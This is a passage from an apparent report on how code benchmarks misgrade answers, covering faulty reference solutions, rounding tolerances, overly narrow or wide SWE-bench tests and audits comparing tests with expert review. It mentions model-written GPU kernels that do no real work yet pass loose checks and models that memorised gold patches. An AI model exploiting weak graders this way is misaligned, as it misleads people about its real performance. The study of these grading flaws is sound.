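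The case for expert review as a general measure would be weakened most if maintainers gave the same verdicts when they graded the same answers again, agreed about what the code does and what the question asks, and still disagreed about whether to accept it. Adding reviewers would not then produce a single correct grade, and anyone publishing a score would have to say whose standard it reflects. People who favour reference implementations could reasonably argue for scoring only the requirements on which everyone agrees.

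The study would take 750 reviews, or 750 hours of work at an hour each. Oliva's team spent 882 hours labelling SWE-Gym. It would probably be harder to find three maintainers who can each spare more than 100 hours than to pay them.

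## Errors inside reference implementations

A program that compares answers with a faulty reference implementation makes the same mistake every time, whereas a reviewer who misjudges one answer may judge the next one correctly. The fault may be a bug, or a loss of accuracy from rounding in an otherwise correct method. The program then rejects correct answers and accepts any that repeat the fault. Shared faults are the hardest to detect because the outputs match.

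### Bugs in HumanEval's solutions

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) looked for bugs in HumanEval's reference solutions as part of the EvalPlus project. They wrote and tested a new solution to every problem, then ran both versions on the same inputs to see where they differed. They found 18 defects, affecting 11% of the problems. Ten of the original solutions had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list or string, and three were too slow on inputs of a reasonable size.

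Problem 124 is to check whether a date is valid. The reference contains these lines:

```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

The programmer meant to reject days below 1 or above 30 in the four months that have 30 days. But Python applies `and` before `or`, so the condition is true whenever the day is above 30, and the reference rejects the 31st of every month. For example, it returns False for 12-31-1999. Parentheses around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix this line.

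None of HumanEval's own tests exposed the bug, but it would have caused false rejections once someone ran the reference on more dates and recorded the results as the expected outputs. Liu and colleagues planned to generate the extra tests for HumanEval+ this way, so they had to replace the references first.

The extra tests lowered almost every score. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%, which put ChatGPT behind two open models that had not beaten it before. These models are now outdated, and the drops mostly reflect wrong answers that the old tests had missed, not errors in the references. Some of the five edge-case defects are debatable, since a question can leave the result for an empty list unspecified, as the median problem does. Even without these five, the ten logic errors affect about 6% of the problems.

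### Reference queries in BIRD and Spider

Researchers have found much higher error rates in text-to-SQL benchmarks, which ask a model to turn an English question into a database query in SQL and compare the query's results with those of a reference query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two of the best-known benchmarks and found errors in 263 of 498 tasks (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, and in 76 of the 121 tasks (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow that have a public reference query.

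Some errors come from the subject matter. One BIRD question is about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference uses a column for K-12, which also counts kindergarten. Others are mistakes in using the database. One Spider question is about the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. The reference passes the two numbers in the wrong order, so it looks up the weather in north-western Ukraine.

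A wrong query can also return the right result by luck. One BIRD reference query is meant to find the slowest lap in a motor race, but it sorts lap times stored as text. Text is sorted character by character, so a lap of 11 minutes would come before one of 2 minutes. No lap in the database exposed the mistake, so Jin and Zhu added one of 11:00.365.

To find the errors, the researchers had an OpenAI model investigate each reference by running queries of its own. Two of them then checked every error it reported, and all four discussed the cases on which those two disagreed. They also searched by hand for repeats of known errors, and included 161 errors that an earlier audit of BIRD had found. The model detected only 138 of those 161, so the true error rates may be higher. But the researchers read the model's argument before deciding, which may have led them to call some defensible queries wrong.

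The headline rates include tasks whose question is ambiguous. Without those, at least 37% of the BIRD tasks and 48% of the Spider tasks have some other error, though that error may be in a hint supplied with the question rather than in the reference query. The best estimate of the error rate in the queries themselves comes from a random sample of 100 tasks from BIRD's full development set, in which Jin and Zhu had to correct 41 reference queries. This puts the rate for the whole set at roughly 31% to 51%.

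They then ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the original and corrected versions of the 100 tasks. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. On average, a system moved five places.

Not all of this movement comes from the references, because Jin and Zhu also rewrote 19 questions and 17 hints. With only 100 tasks, a few changed verdicts can also reorder systems whose scores are close. But the ranking on the original 100 tasks had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set and only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected tasks, so people choosing a system had little reason to trust the leaderboard's order.

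### Running a reference through its own tests

The simplest check on a reference is to grade it as if it were an answer. Kim did this for all 113 tasks in DeepSWE in under an hour, for less than a dollar. Every reference failed on the first run. Kim suspected a fault in the set-up, since 113 separate bugs were much less likely, and found that the rented machine lacked software the grader needed. With that software installed, four references still failed, and they failed again when Kim ran each one alone.

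Those four failures could come from wrong solutions, a faulty checking program, an unreliable test, or changes in the software environment since Datacurve built the task. Kim leaves the cause open. Datacurve doesn't grade answers against the reference, so a bad reference would do no harm by itself, but a bad checking program would. Until someone finds the cause, the verdicts on those four tasks are in doubt.

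This check takes so little effort that every benchmark could include it, and the audit of CodeAssay showed that it finds problems. Yet Cao and colleagues found that 46% of the code benchmarks they surveyed had no quality check, and only 1.2% checked quality by running the code.

However, passing its tests is weak evidence that a reference implementation is correct. HumanEval's date-validation function passed all its tests even though it rejects December 31. A text-to-SQL reference query can't fail, because the grader would be comparing the query's results with themselves.

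### Rounding errors and tolerances

A reference can implement the right formula and still return the wrong number. Computers store most fractions only approximately, and they round after each step of a calculation. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore disagree in the last digit, so graders usually accept any answer that is close enough:

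|answer − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

Here atol, the absolute tolerance, is a fixed allowance, and rtol, the relative tolerance, is an allowance proportional to the size of the reference value.

Rounding is usually harmless, but subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers can turn a tiny error into a total one. Sample variance, a measure of how spread out n numbers are, has two formulas that are equal on paper:

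s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)

s² = (Σxᵢ² − (Σxᵢ)²/n) / (n − 1)

The program must compute the mean x̄ before it can use the first formula, so it goes through the data twice. With the second, it needs only one pass. For the numbers 1,000,000,001, 1,000,000,002 and 1,000,000,003, the differences from the mean are −1, 0 and 1, so the first formula correctly gives (1 + 0 + 1)/2 = 1.

In the one-pass formula, the exact value of Σxᵢ² is 3,000,000,012,000,000,014, and that of (Σxᵢ)²/n is 3,000,000,012,000,000,012. The difference is 2, and half of that is 1, the correct variance. But Python's floating-point numbers hold only about 16 significant digits, and at this size adjacent ones are 512 apart. Both values round to 3,000,000,012,000,000,000, so the program returns a variance of 0.

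If the one-pass function is the reference, the grader rejects the correct answer of 1. A larger relative tolerance wouldn't help, because any proportion of 0 is 0. An absolute tolerance of 1 would let the answer pass, but the grader would then also accept 0.9 for data whose true variance is 0.01.

### Comparing GPU code with PyTorch

Tolerances matter a great deal in benchmarks of GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in machine learning on graphics processors. In *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a model must write faster versions of 250 pieces of code that use PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The original PyTorch code is the reference. The grader runs both versions on five random inputs of a fixed size and compares the outputs element by element, using the tolerance formula above.

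To test whether five inputs were enough, Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. Fifty kernels were right every time, 19 returned wrong values every time, and the rest crashed, didn't compile or returned output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. But the extra inputs came from the same generator and had the same size, so the test could not reveal faults that appear only on different kinds of input.

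*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later reported such faults. A kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, returned its input unchanged. It passed, with a recorded speed-up of 374 times, because the standard inputs lie between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. Negating the inputs would have exposed it, so Zhang and colleagues added negated and rescaled inputs. They also found three tasks in which the PyTorch reference itself always outputs zero, so a kernel that does no work would be correct.

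In other tasks, a kernel that does no work gives the wrong output but still passes because the tolerance is too loose. KernelBench now allows an absolute difference of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a task whose correct outputs are fractions that sum to 1 across 393,216 elements. Each is about 0.0000025, roughly 4,000 times smaller than the 16-bit tolerance, so an output of all zeros passes. Two generated kernels passed this way.

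Checking only the final output can also miss faults. *MKEvolve* (2026) points out that later steps in a long calculation may partly absorb an error from an earlier one.

It is harder to say how many faulty kernels pass in practice. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) applied stricter checks to 2,638 generated kernels that a public collection had recorded as successful. They found that 62.1% broke at least one rule, and 39.5% broke a rule that involves no tolerance. The standard test passed 1,487 kernels that the stricter checks rejected, while the reverse was true for only 14.

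Most of the 39.5% comes from a single rule, and without it the figure drops to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha put infinities and NaNs ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation) into the inputs and required the output to contain them in the same places as the reference output. They argue that this is fair because each kernel is meant to be a drop-in replacement for its PyTorch module. The rule is reasonable for production code, where a hidden NaN can conceal a fault. But an author asked only for a faster version might not have expected such inputs, so the 39.5% partly reflects a judgement about what the question covers.

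### When the reference is less accurate than the answer

All of these checks assume that the reference output is close to the true value. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, shows that this can fail even for well-tested library code. Many kernels use a 16-bit format called bf16, in which a single rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. For one output of a correct human-written kernel from the Liger-Kernel library, the values were:

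| Computed by | Value |
|---|---|
| The kernel under test | 0.00146484 |
| PyTorch in bf16 (the usual reference) | 0.0018158 |
| A 64-bit calculation | 0.00146491 |

The kernel's output is almost exactly right, while the reference's output is 24% too high. The two differ by about 0.00035, but PyTorch's default tolerance for bf16 allows only about 0.00004 here, so the test rejects the kernel. Across 1,680 runs of correct Liger kernels, 24% failed under the default tolerances.

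Loosening the tolerance causes the opposite problem. For one operation, Shi found that correct kernels needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs but 0.125 on inputs that magnify rounding errors. A grader that uses 0.125 for both will accept errors on ordinary inputs many times larger than any a correct kernel would produce. A test in the software library vLLM missed a bug that read from the wrong place in memory. The test had both tolerances set to 0.5 and also skipped some cases.

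One remedy is to run the reference at higher precision than the answer. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) combines a 64-bit reference with inputs of varying size. This method caught all nine kernels with planted bugs and passed all 15 correct ones, although a test on 24 hand-picked kernels is weak evidence of error rates in general.

Shi replaces the fixed tolerance with a separate limit for each output element, calculated from the rounding steps that a correct kernel may take on that input. On one type of GPU, this method caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while the best fixed tolerance caught 83. It rejected no correct kernels in the 33,960 main runs. However, someone has to write down every rounding step, and Shi got one wrong during development, which made the method reject correct kernels until an audit found the mistake.

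Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends that people carefully inspect high-scoring code even after it has passed every automated check.

### Certified reference values

Statisticians have long had a remedy for inaccurate references. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes the *Statistical Reference Datasets*, which contain data and certified results for calculations such as means, standard deviations and regressions. NIST calculated the standard deviations using 500 digits and rounded only the final results, to 15 significant digits. Anyone can run a program on the data and count how many digits of its output match the certified results.

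One of the datasets contains only the numbers 10,000,001, 10,000,003 and 10,000,002, whose certified standard deviation is 1. The one-pass formula gives the correct result with Python's usual numbers but returns 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, so this dataset is enough to show that a 32-bit reference using the formula is unsafe.

Certified values exist only for particular data, so a grader who wants to test thousands of new inputs must compute them another way. A slow, high-precision version of the reference can do this, since it needs to run only once per input. But higher precision won't correct a wrong formula. A program that divides by n instead of n − 1 gives a standard deviation of about 0.816 for those three numbers at any precision, so a person still has to check that the formula is the one the question asks for.

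### Mistakes that the reference and the answer share

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs by different people would rarely fail on the same input. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether a simple missile-defence system should launch an interceptor. All worked from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted.

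Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with a trusted version's. Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Given how often each program failed, independent failures would have produced only about 130 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

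The students had not copied from each other, but they had found the same parts of the problem difficult. For example, some compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This is mathematically correct, but the cosine hardly changes near zero degrees, so with limited precision two different angles can look equal. Programs that fail on the same input can return different wrong outputs, so a comparison would still have revealed some of these failures.

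Jin and Zhu found two tasks in the BIRD benchmark whose reference queries left out SQL's DISTINCT keyword where it was needed. Without DISTINCT, a query that counts patients with a certain test result can count the same patient twice if the database has one row for each test. CHESS answered both tasks correctly, but the benchmark marked its answers wrong. It accepted the answers from another system, SFT CodeS-15B, which made the same mistake as the reference queries.

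A model is more likely to make the same error as the reference implementation when the two share a source. The model's training data may include the faulty reference solution, or the model and the reference may both follow the same flawed tutorial. If a language model wrote the reference, another model trained on similar text may misinterpret the question in the same way.

A match with the reference is weaker evidence that the model is right when the two share a source of mistakes. Suppose, for example, that the reference and the model are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on about 10 questions and both are right on about 810. Even if they always give the same result when both are wrong, only 10 of the 820 matches, or 1.2%, are false acceptances. Now suppose that because of a shared source, half of the model's mistakes are also in the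 reference. Both are then wrong on 50 questions and right on 850, so 50 of the 900 matches, or 5.6%, are false acceptances. A match is now more than four times as likely to be wrong, although the model and the reference each have the same error rate as before.

Programs written separately can also disagree so much that none of them makes a safe reference. *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (Hatton and Roberts, 1994) compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data. The packages implemented the same or similar published algorithms in the same programming language, and ran on the same data with the same settings. The disagreement between their results grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code, and it was not random, so averaging the nine results would not reliably have removed it. A grader who picked one package as the reference and set a tight tolerance would have rejected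 the other eight without knowing whether the chosen one was the most accurate.

### Finding out how common these errors are

The error rates reported so far range from 6% for logic errors in HumanEval to about 41% for queries in BIRD, and the audits used different methods on different kinds of task, so the results don't support a general figure. To estimate the error rate of a particular benchmark, experts would have to audit a random sample of its tasks.

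Auditing only the tasks that good models fail makes wrong references look much more common than they are. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 50 of them with a wrong reference, and a model answers 90% of the questions correctly. It fails 95 of the 950 tasks that have a sound reference. On the other 50, its 45 correct answers fail, and so do three of its five wrong ones, while the other two contain the same mistake as the reference and pass. An auditor who reads only the 143 failures misses the two wrong answers that passed, and finds 48 wrong references. That is 34% of the tasks audited, although the true rate is 5%. If the model were right 99% of the time, wrong references would account for over 80% of its failures.

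For a random sample of tasks, an expert should write a solution from the question alone and compare its output with the reference's, much as Liu and colleagues did with HumanEval. A second expert would examine every difference and record whether the reference is wrong or the question is unclear, so that the two are counted separately. Reading the reference as well would help catch cases like the lap times, where a wrong query happens to return the right row. If about 5% of the references are wrong, a sample of 400 tasks would estimate the rate to within about two percentage points.

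## References that demand more than the question asked

Even a bug-free reference implementation can cause false rejections, because the tests written for it may check choices that the question left open. SWE-bench is especially prone to this problem because developers wrote its tests to confirm their own fixes. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that adds stricter tests to SWE-bench, assumes that a correct change must at least pass the developers' own tests, but this is false for many tasks.

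### A function name and two extra bugs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two such tasks. The first, pylint-4551, concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user reported that it ignored type hints, which are a programmer's notes on what type a value should have. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

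The merged fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. If a model puts the same logic in an existing function or gives its helper another name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file. The answer would fail even if its diagram were exactly what the user asked for. OpenAI calls tests like these narrow because they accept only one way of writing the solution.

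The second task, sympy-18199, concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user noticed that it missed the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, it did not return 0 as a fifth root when a was 17 × 17 and p was 17.

A model can fix the reported bug by checking for the case where zero is a root and adding it. But the pull request behind the task fixed three reported issues and, among other things, made the function accept a p that is not prime. The task description covers only the missing zero, while the hidden tests, which OpenAI calls "wide", cover all three issues. Models often fixed the bug in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

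A person who knew only the question would accept both answers. Both tasks could be fixed without giving up reference checking. The pylint test could examine the diagram instead of importing the helper, or the description could give the helper's name. The sympy description could include the other two issues, or the benchmark could drop their tests. But someone has to notice the mismatch first, and three expert audits show how hard that is.

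### Screening SWE-bench in 2024

The first audit produced SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had found tasks like scikit-learn-14520, in which a user pointed out that a function ignored its `copy` argument. The developers decided to phase the argument out, and the hidden test requires the exact wording of their deprecation warning, including the version that would remove the argument. The model can't see the pull request discussion in which they settled on that wording.

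OpenAI had 93 developers experienced in Python examine 1,699 tasks, with three developers labelling each task separately. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and how far the tests would reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 on either scale meant that the task was unfit for use. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three labels, so a 2 or 3 from one developer was enough to remove a task.

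By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had unfair tests. These flaws and other serious problems disqualified 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540, of which 500 became SWE-bench Verified.

The 68.3% probably overstates how many tasks were unfair. If each developer mistakenly gave a severe label to 10% of the sound tasks, and these mistakes were independent, the rule would remove 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the sound tasks. OpenAI called the filter "likely to be overzealous" and accepted the loss to gain more confidence in the remaining tasks. The low agreement among the developers also suggests that many removals rested on a minority view.

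GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks that remained after filtering, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Some of that gain came from a higher share of easy tasks, but average scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which is consistent with the filter having removed tasks that were nearly impossible to pass.

### The tasks that models kept failing

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to limits in the models or flaws in the tasks. It picked the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

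They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Narrow tests affected 35.5% of the 138, wide tests affected 18.8%, and another 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that a capable model kept failing. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. That is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362, but unfair tests are probably much rarer there, since o3 passed those tasks consistently.

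It is surprising that any of the 82 survived the 2024 screening, which removed tasks if a single developer objected. They probably survived because a reviewer has to imagine the solutions a test might reject. A reviewer can easily miss the problem when reading the pylint test beside the merged fix, but is much less likely to miss it after seeing several working solutions fail on the same import.

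OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because models that had memorised gold patches could supply details the questions left out. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

SWE-Bench Pro had tried to prevent this problem by adding written requirements to each issue, along with an interface section for details such as the names and arguments of new functions. Wu and colleagues observe that these additions reduce ambiguity but also change the task, because the model works from an edited specification instead of the report a user wrote. SWE-Bench Pro acknowledged that its tests could still reject valid alternatives.

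OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 suspicious tasks. Those tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task inside its codebase, where they could run tests and look for conventions that might settle an unclear point, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task.

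The agent pipeline marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the human reviewers marked 249 (34.1%). OpenAI puts the rate at about 30%. Both reviews began with the same 286 tasks, so neither could find flaws in the 445 that the filter had passed.

The engineers and the pipeline also categorized the flaws in each task, and their categories overlapped in 74% of cases. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the engineers could read the pipeline's analysis after forming their own first opinion. They differed most over tests that were too weak, which the engineers chose as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the pipeline in 4.1%.

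A "broken" task may accept wrong answers because its tests are weak, rather than reject good ones. If all the broken tasks, 30% of the total, were impossible to pass, no model could score above 70%, but the best model had reached 80.3%. At least 10.3 of those percentage points must have come from broken tasks, so the model passed at least a third of them.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it. OpenAI had released the labels from the 2024 screening, but Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that it published the findings of both 2026 audits without the labels for individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't easily check either audit.

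### Repairing the questions

Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, responded with a revised version in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours judging the faults that automated audits had reported. Under the rule they followed, the instruction must state any behaviour that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the gold patch achieves it. They dropped tasks in which a test checked how the gold patch happened to be written.

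One repaired task comes from vuls, a security scanner that had to list the applications installed on a Mac. If the scanner can't read an application's name, it has to use the name of the application's folder. Models' solutions reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`, and the instruction did not mention removing the `.app` ending. The engineers added that detail to the instruction. None of the model set-ups tested on the old version solved the task, while all five tested on the new version did.

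The revision repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The main defect was unstated requirements in only 141 of these and instructions that contradicted the tests in another 15. The largest group, 247 tasks, had faults in the grading program or its environment, so far fewer than 480 questions were unfair.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. It fails only four, so false rejections can affect at most 0.6% of its answers. But Dan and colleagues had looked for faults partly by studying the failed attempts of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. This exposed 39 tasks that a comparison of the instructions with the tests had missed. However, the repairs are most likely to have removed the obstacles that those two models ran into, and some tests could still reject valid approaches that neither model tried.

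### Datacurve's audit

The three OpenAI audits counted flawed tasks. Datacurve counted wrong verdicts on individual answers, in an audit it published in May 2026 with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, which makes about 900 answers per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each answer really solved the problem. VentureBeat gives the results:

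| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| False rejections | 24.0% | 1.1% |

Nearly a quarter of all the answers Datacurve examined were, in its judge's opinion, correct answers that SWE-Bench Pro's graders rejected. The article's figure of 24% could mean a share of all answers or only of the correct ones, but the overall error rate of 32% shows that it means all answers. If 24% were a share of the correct answers, and the 8.5% for wrong answers accepted were a share of the wrong ones, the overall rate would be a weighted average of the two and so could not exceed 24%. As shares of all answers, they add up to 32.5%, close to the reported total.

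These figures warrant caution because the judge was a language model rather than a panel of engineers, and Datacurve had a commercial interest in showing that its grading was better than its rival's. The effective sample is also smaller than 900 answers, because one strict test can reject many answers to the same task. In the extreme case, where each task's tests reject either all of its answers or none, the audit would amount to 30 observations, and the 24% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

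Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the false acceptances independently in *TestJack* and found many more. For each answer that had passed, an AI agent wrote new tests for requirements it suspected the answer had missed. It kept a test only if the gold patch passed it, and a second agent then checked that the question asked for the tested behaviour. They found that 219 of 1,462 answers (15%) had passed wrongly on SWE-Bench Pro, and 1,240 of 6,236 (20%) on DeepSWE, compared with Datacurve's 0.3% on DeepSWE.

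The difference in the answers the two audits covered can hardly explain such a large gap on DeepSWE. Either Datacurve's judge was too lenient or the new tests were too strict, and one DeepSWE task shows how difficult it can be to decide which. The question requires a program to write its output to a file when the user gives a destination such as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The reference also handles file names that contain a colon, but many answers don't. Yao and colleagues treat this as a gap in the question and don't count it against the answers.

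They could not always keep to that distinction. In a cheaper version of the method, they took tests written for one answer and ran them on all the other answers to the same task. These tests rejected 1,822 DeepSWE answers, but the individual audits had rejected only about half of those. Yao and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to underspecified questions. Evidently, new tests can also demand more than the question asked, even when the people writing them try to avoid it. The method examines only answers that passed, so it cannot be used to check Datacurve's 24%.

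### How grading errors move a score

Let c be the share of a model's answers that are truly correct, r the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and a the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The observed score is then

s = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

The first term is the correct answers that pass, and the second is the wrong answers that pass. Subtracting c gives the error in the score:

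s − c = (1 − c)a − cr

Here (1 − c)a is the share of all answers that are falsely accepted, and cr is the share that are falsely rejected. Datacurve reported both shares, so for SWE-Bench Pro the error is 8.5 − 24.0 = −15.5 percentage points, which means the benchmark would understate the models' average success by that amount. If 60% of the answers were correct, the measured success rate would be 44.5%, and the grader would be rejecting 24/60, or 40%, of the correct answers.

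The estimate is sensitive to the number of false acceptances. If these made up 15% of all answers, as in the audit by Yao and colleagues, the score would be only nine points too low. If they made up 24%, the average score would be exactly right, although nearly half of the verdicts would be wrong. Those errors would matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to use a particular answer, though not to someone who wanted only the average.

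A grader that makes errors at the same rates for every model still ranks them correctly, because the formula can be rewritten as

s = a + c(1 − r − a)

As long as r + a is less than 1, a model with a higher c still gets a higher s, but the gaps between models shrink.

The order can change when the rates differ. Suppose that the grader accepts no wrong answers but rejects one model's correct answers more often than another's:

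| | True success (c) | False-rejection rate (r) | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 70% × 0.7 = 49% |
| Model B | 60% | 10% | 60% × 0.9 = 54% |

Model A is ten points better than model B but appears five points worse. With A's rate at 30%, B scores higher if its rate is below about 18%. This could happen if B tends to choose the same names and messages as the project's developers, while A writes equally good code in a different style.

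### What happened when researchers loosened the tests

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for this effect on a real leaderboard. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. On a separate set of clear cases, they flagged 89% of the tasks that human audits had found unfair and 4% of those that seemed fair. The models did not see the codebases, so they could not tell when an existing convention settled a detail.

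The researchers then tested the flags on SWE-bench Verified. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen only the test requirements that the descriptions left open, and regraded 2,186 failed answers from the leaderboard's top 30 submissions. With the looser tests, 61% passed.

In pylint-4661, for example, a user asked for pylint to stop storing its data in `~/.pylint.d` and to follow a standard that puts data under `~/.local/share`. The hidden test requires the folder for temporary cached files instead. All 30 submissions failed the hidden test, including one that used the location named in the issue, and all 30 passed a looser test. But that test would also have accepted `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

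Loosening any test lets more answers pass, so some of the 61% may have been wrong. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed answers to those tasks then passed. Most of these answers came from five tasks. The researchers read some of the answers to each, and in four of the five, those answers fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered.

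If every newly passing answer were correct, each of the 30 submissions would pass 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Atlassian's Rovo Dev would rise from joint sixth place (384 tasks) to second (438). Live-SWE-agent running Claude Opus 4.5 would fall from joint first (396) to fourth (434).

If we ignore false acceptances, these gains imply false-rejection rates between about 8% and 14%. That range is much narrower than the 10% to 30% in the example with models A and B, but the top submissions were so close that small differences reordered them. Both the gains and the new ranking are upper-limit estimates because they count every answer that passed a looser test as correct.

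### Collecting several valid solutions

Defenders of reference checking believe careful authors can write tests that accept nearly every valid answer, while supporters of expert review expect models to keep producing valid answers that no test author foresaw. The most direct way to settle this is to collect several valid solutions to each question and check whether they all pass.

Several programmers would write solutions from the question and the codebase, without seeing the reference or the hidden tests. Other experts would judge each solution against the question before anyone ran the tests. If the tests then rejected a solution the experts had accepted, someone would check whether the question supports the failing line of the test. If it doesn't, the solution would be a concrete example of a false rejection.

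One extra solution per question isn't enough. Suppose that a task's tests reject a share f of the valid solutions that programmers would write. The probability that k independent solutions all pass, leaving the fault hidden, is

(1 − f)ᵏ

If a faulty test rejects 30% of solutions (f = 30%), one solution will fail to reveal the fault 70% of the time, and five will fail to reveal it 17% of the time. When Dan and colleagues repaired an instruction, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone and pass the hidden tests. This was a good check, but with only one solution it would often miss such a fault. At an hour to write each solution and fifteen minutes to review it, five solutions to each of 100 tasks would take 625 hours, about one and a half times as long as the engineers spent on that revision.

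The calculation also assumes that programmers choose their solutions independently, but they often settle on the same approach. Models can easily add variety. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 model-written changes for 619 tasks, with an average of about 45 passing changes per task. They used these to evaluate tests written by AI agents. The tests from GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the gold patch in 59% of tasks but accepted only half of the other passing changes on average.

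Their collection can't show whether the official tests are too strict, because its labels come from those same tests. A correct change that the tests rejected would be among the 54,830 labelled incorrect. Experts could look for such changes by judging a random sample from both groups without knowing the labels.

The sample should also include wrong solutions so that the study can measure false acceptances, because a test that accepts everything would pass every valid solution. The study should report false rejections separately for each model, since rates that vary between 5% and 15% might change the ranking, while a rate of 10% for every model would not.

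If repaired tests rejected only one or two valid solutions in a hundred, at similar rates for all models, there would be little reason to pay experts to read failed answers when comparing models. If they rejected one in ten, an expert would have to read the failed answers before anyone could trust one model's narrow lead over another. Where experts can't agree on whether a solution is valid, the question needs rewriting before experts or tests can grade the answers.

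## The same answers judged by both methods

An audit can show that a benchmark's tests are too strict or too weak, but measuring how often a skilled reviewer would overturn the result requires grading the same answers with both tests and reviewers. METR has done this twice with code changes. A team from Zhejiang University and the University of Stuttgart has also examined the faults in answers that pass the tests.

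### A small comparison in 2025

The earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to fix each one, and 38% of its attempts passed hidden tests written by the projects' developers. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged that all 15 needed substantial extra work before the projects could merge them.

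Four of the 15 had passed the tests. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one had a fault in its core behaviour that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable. The projects' developers had originally spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue.

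One attempt added a function that slices a string by visible characters, so that an emoji built from several codes counts as one character. It passed all 26 test cases, and METR considered its core code functionally identical to the human version. But the attempt was longer than the human version, recounted the characters itself when the project already had a function for that, and had too few tests and too little documentation. METR thought it needed 15 minutes' work.

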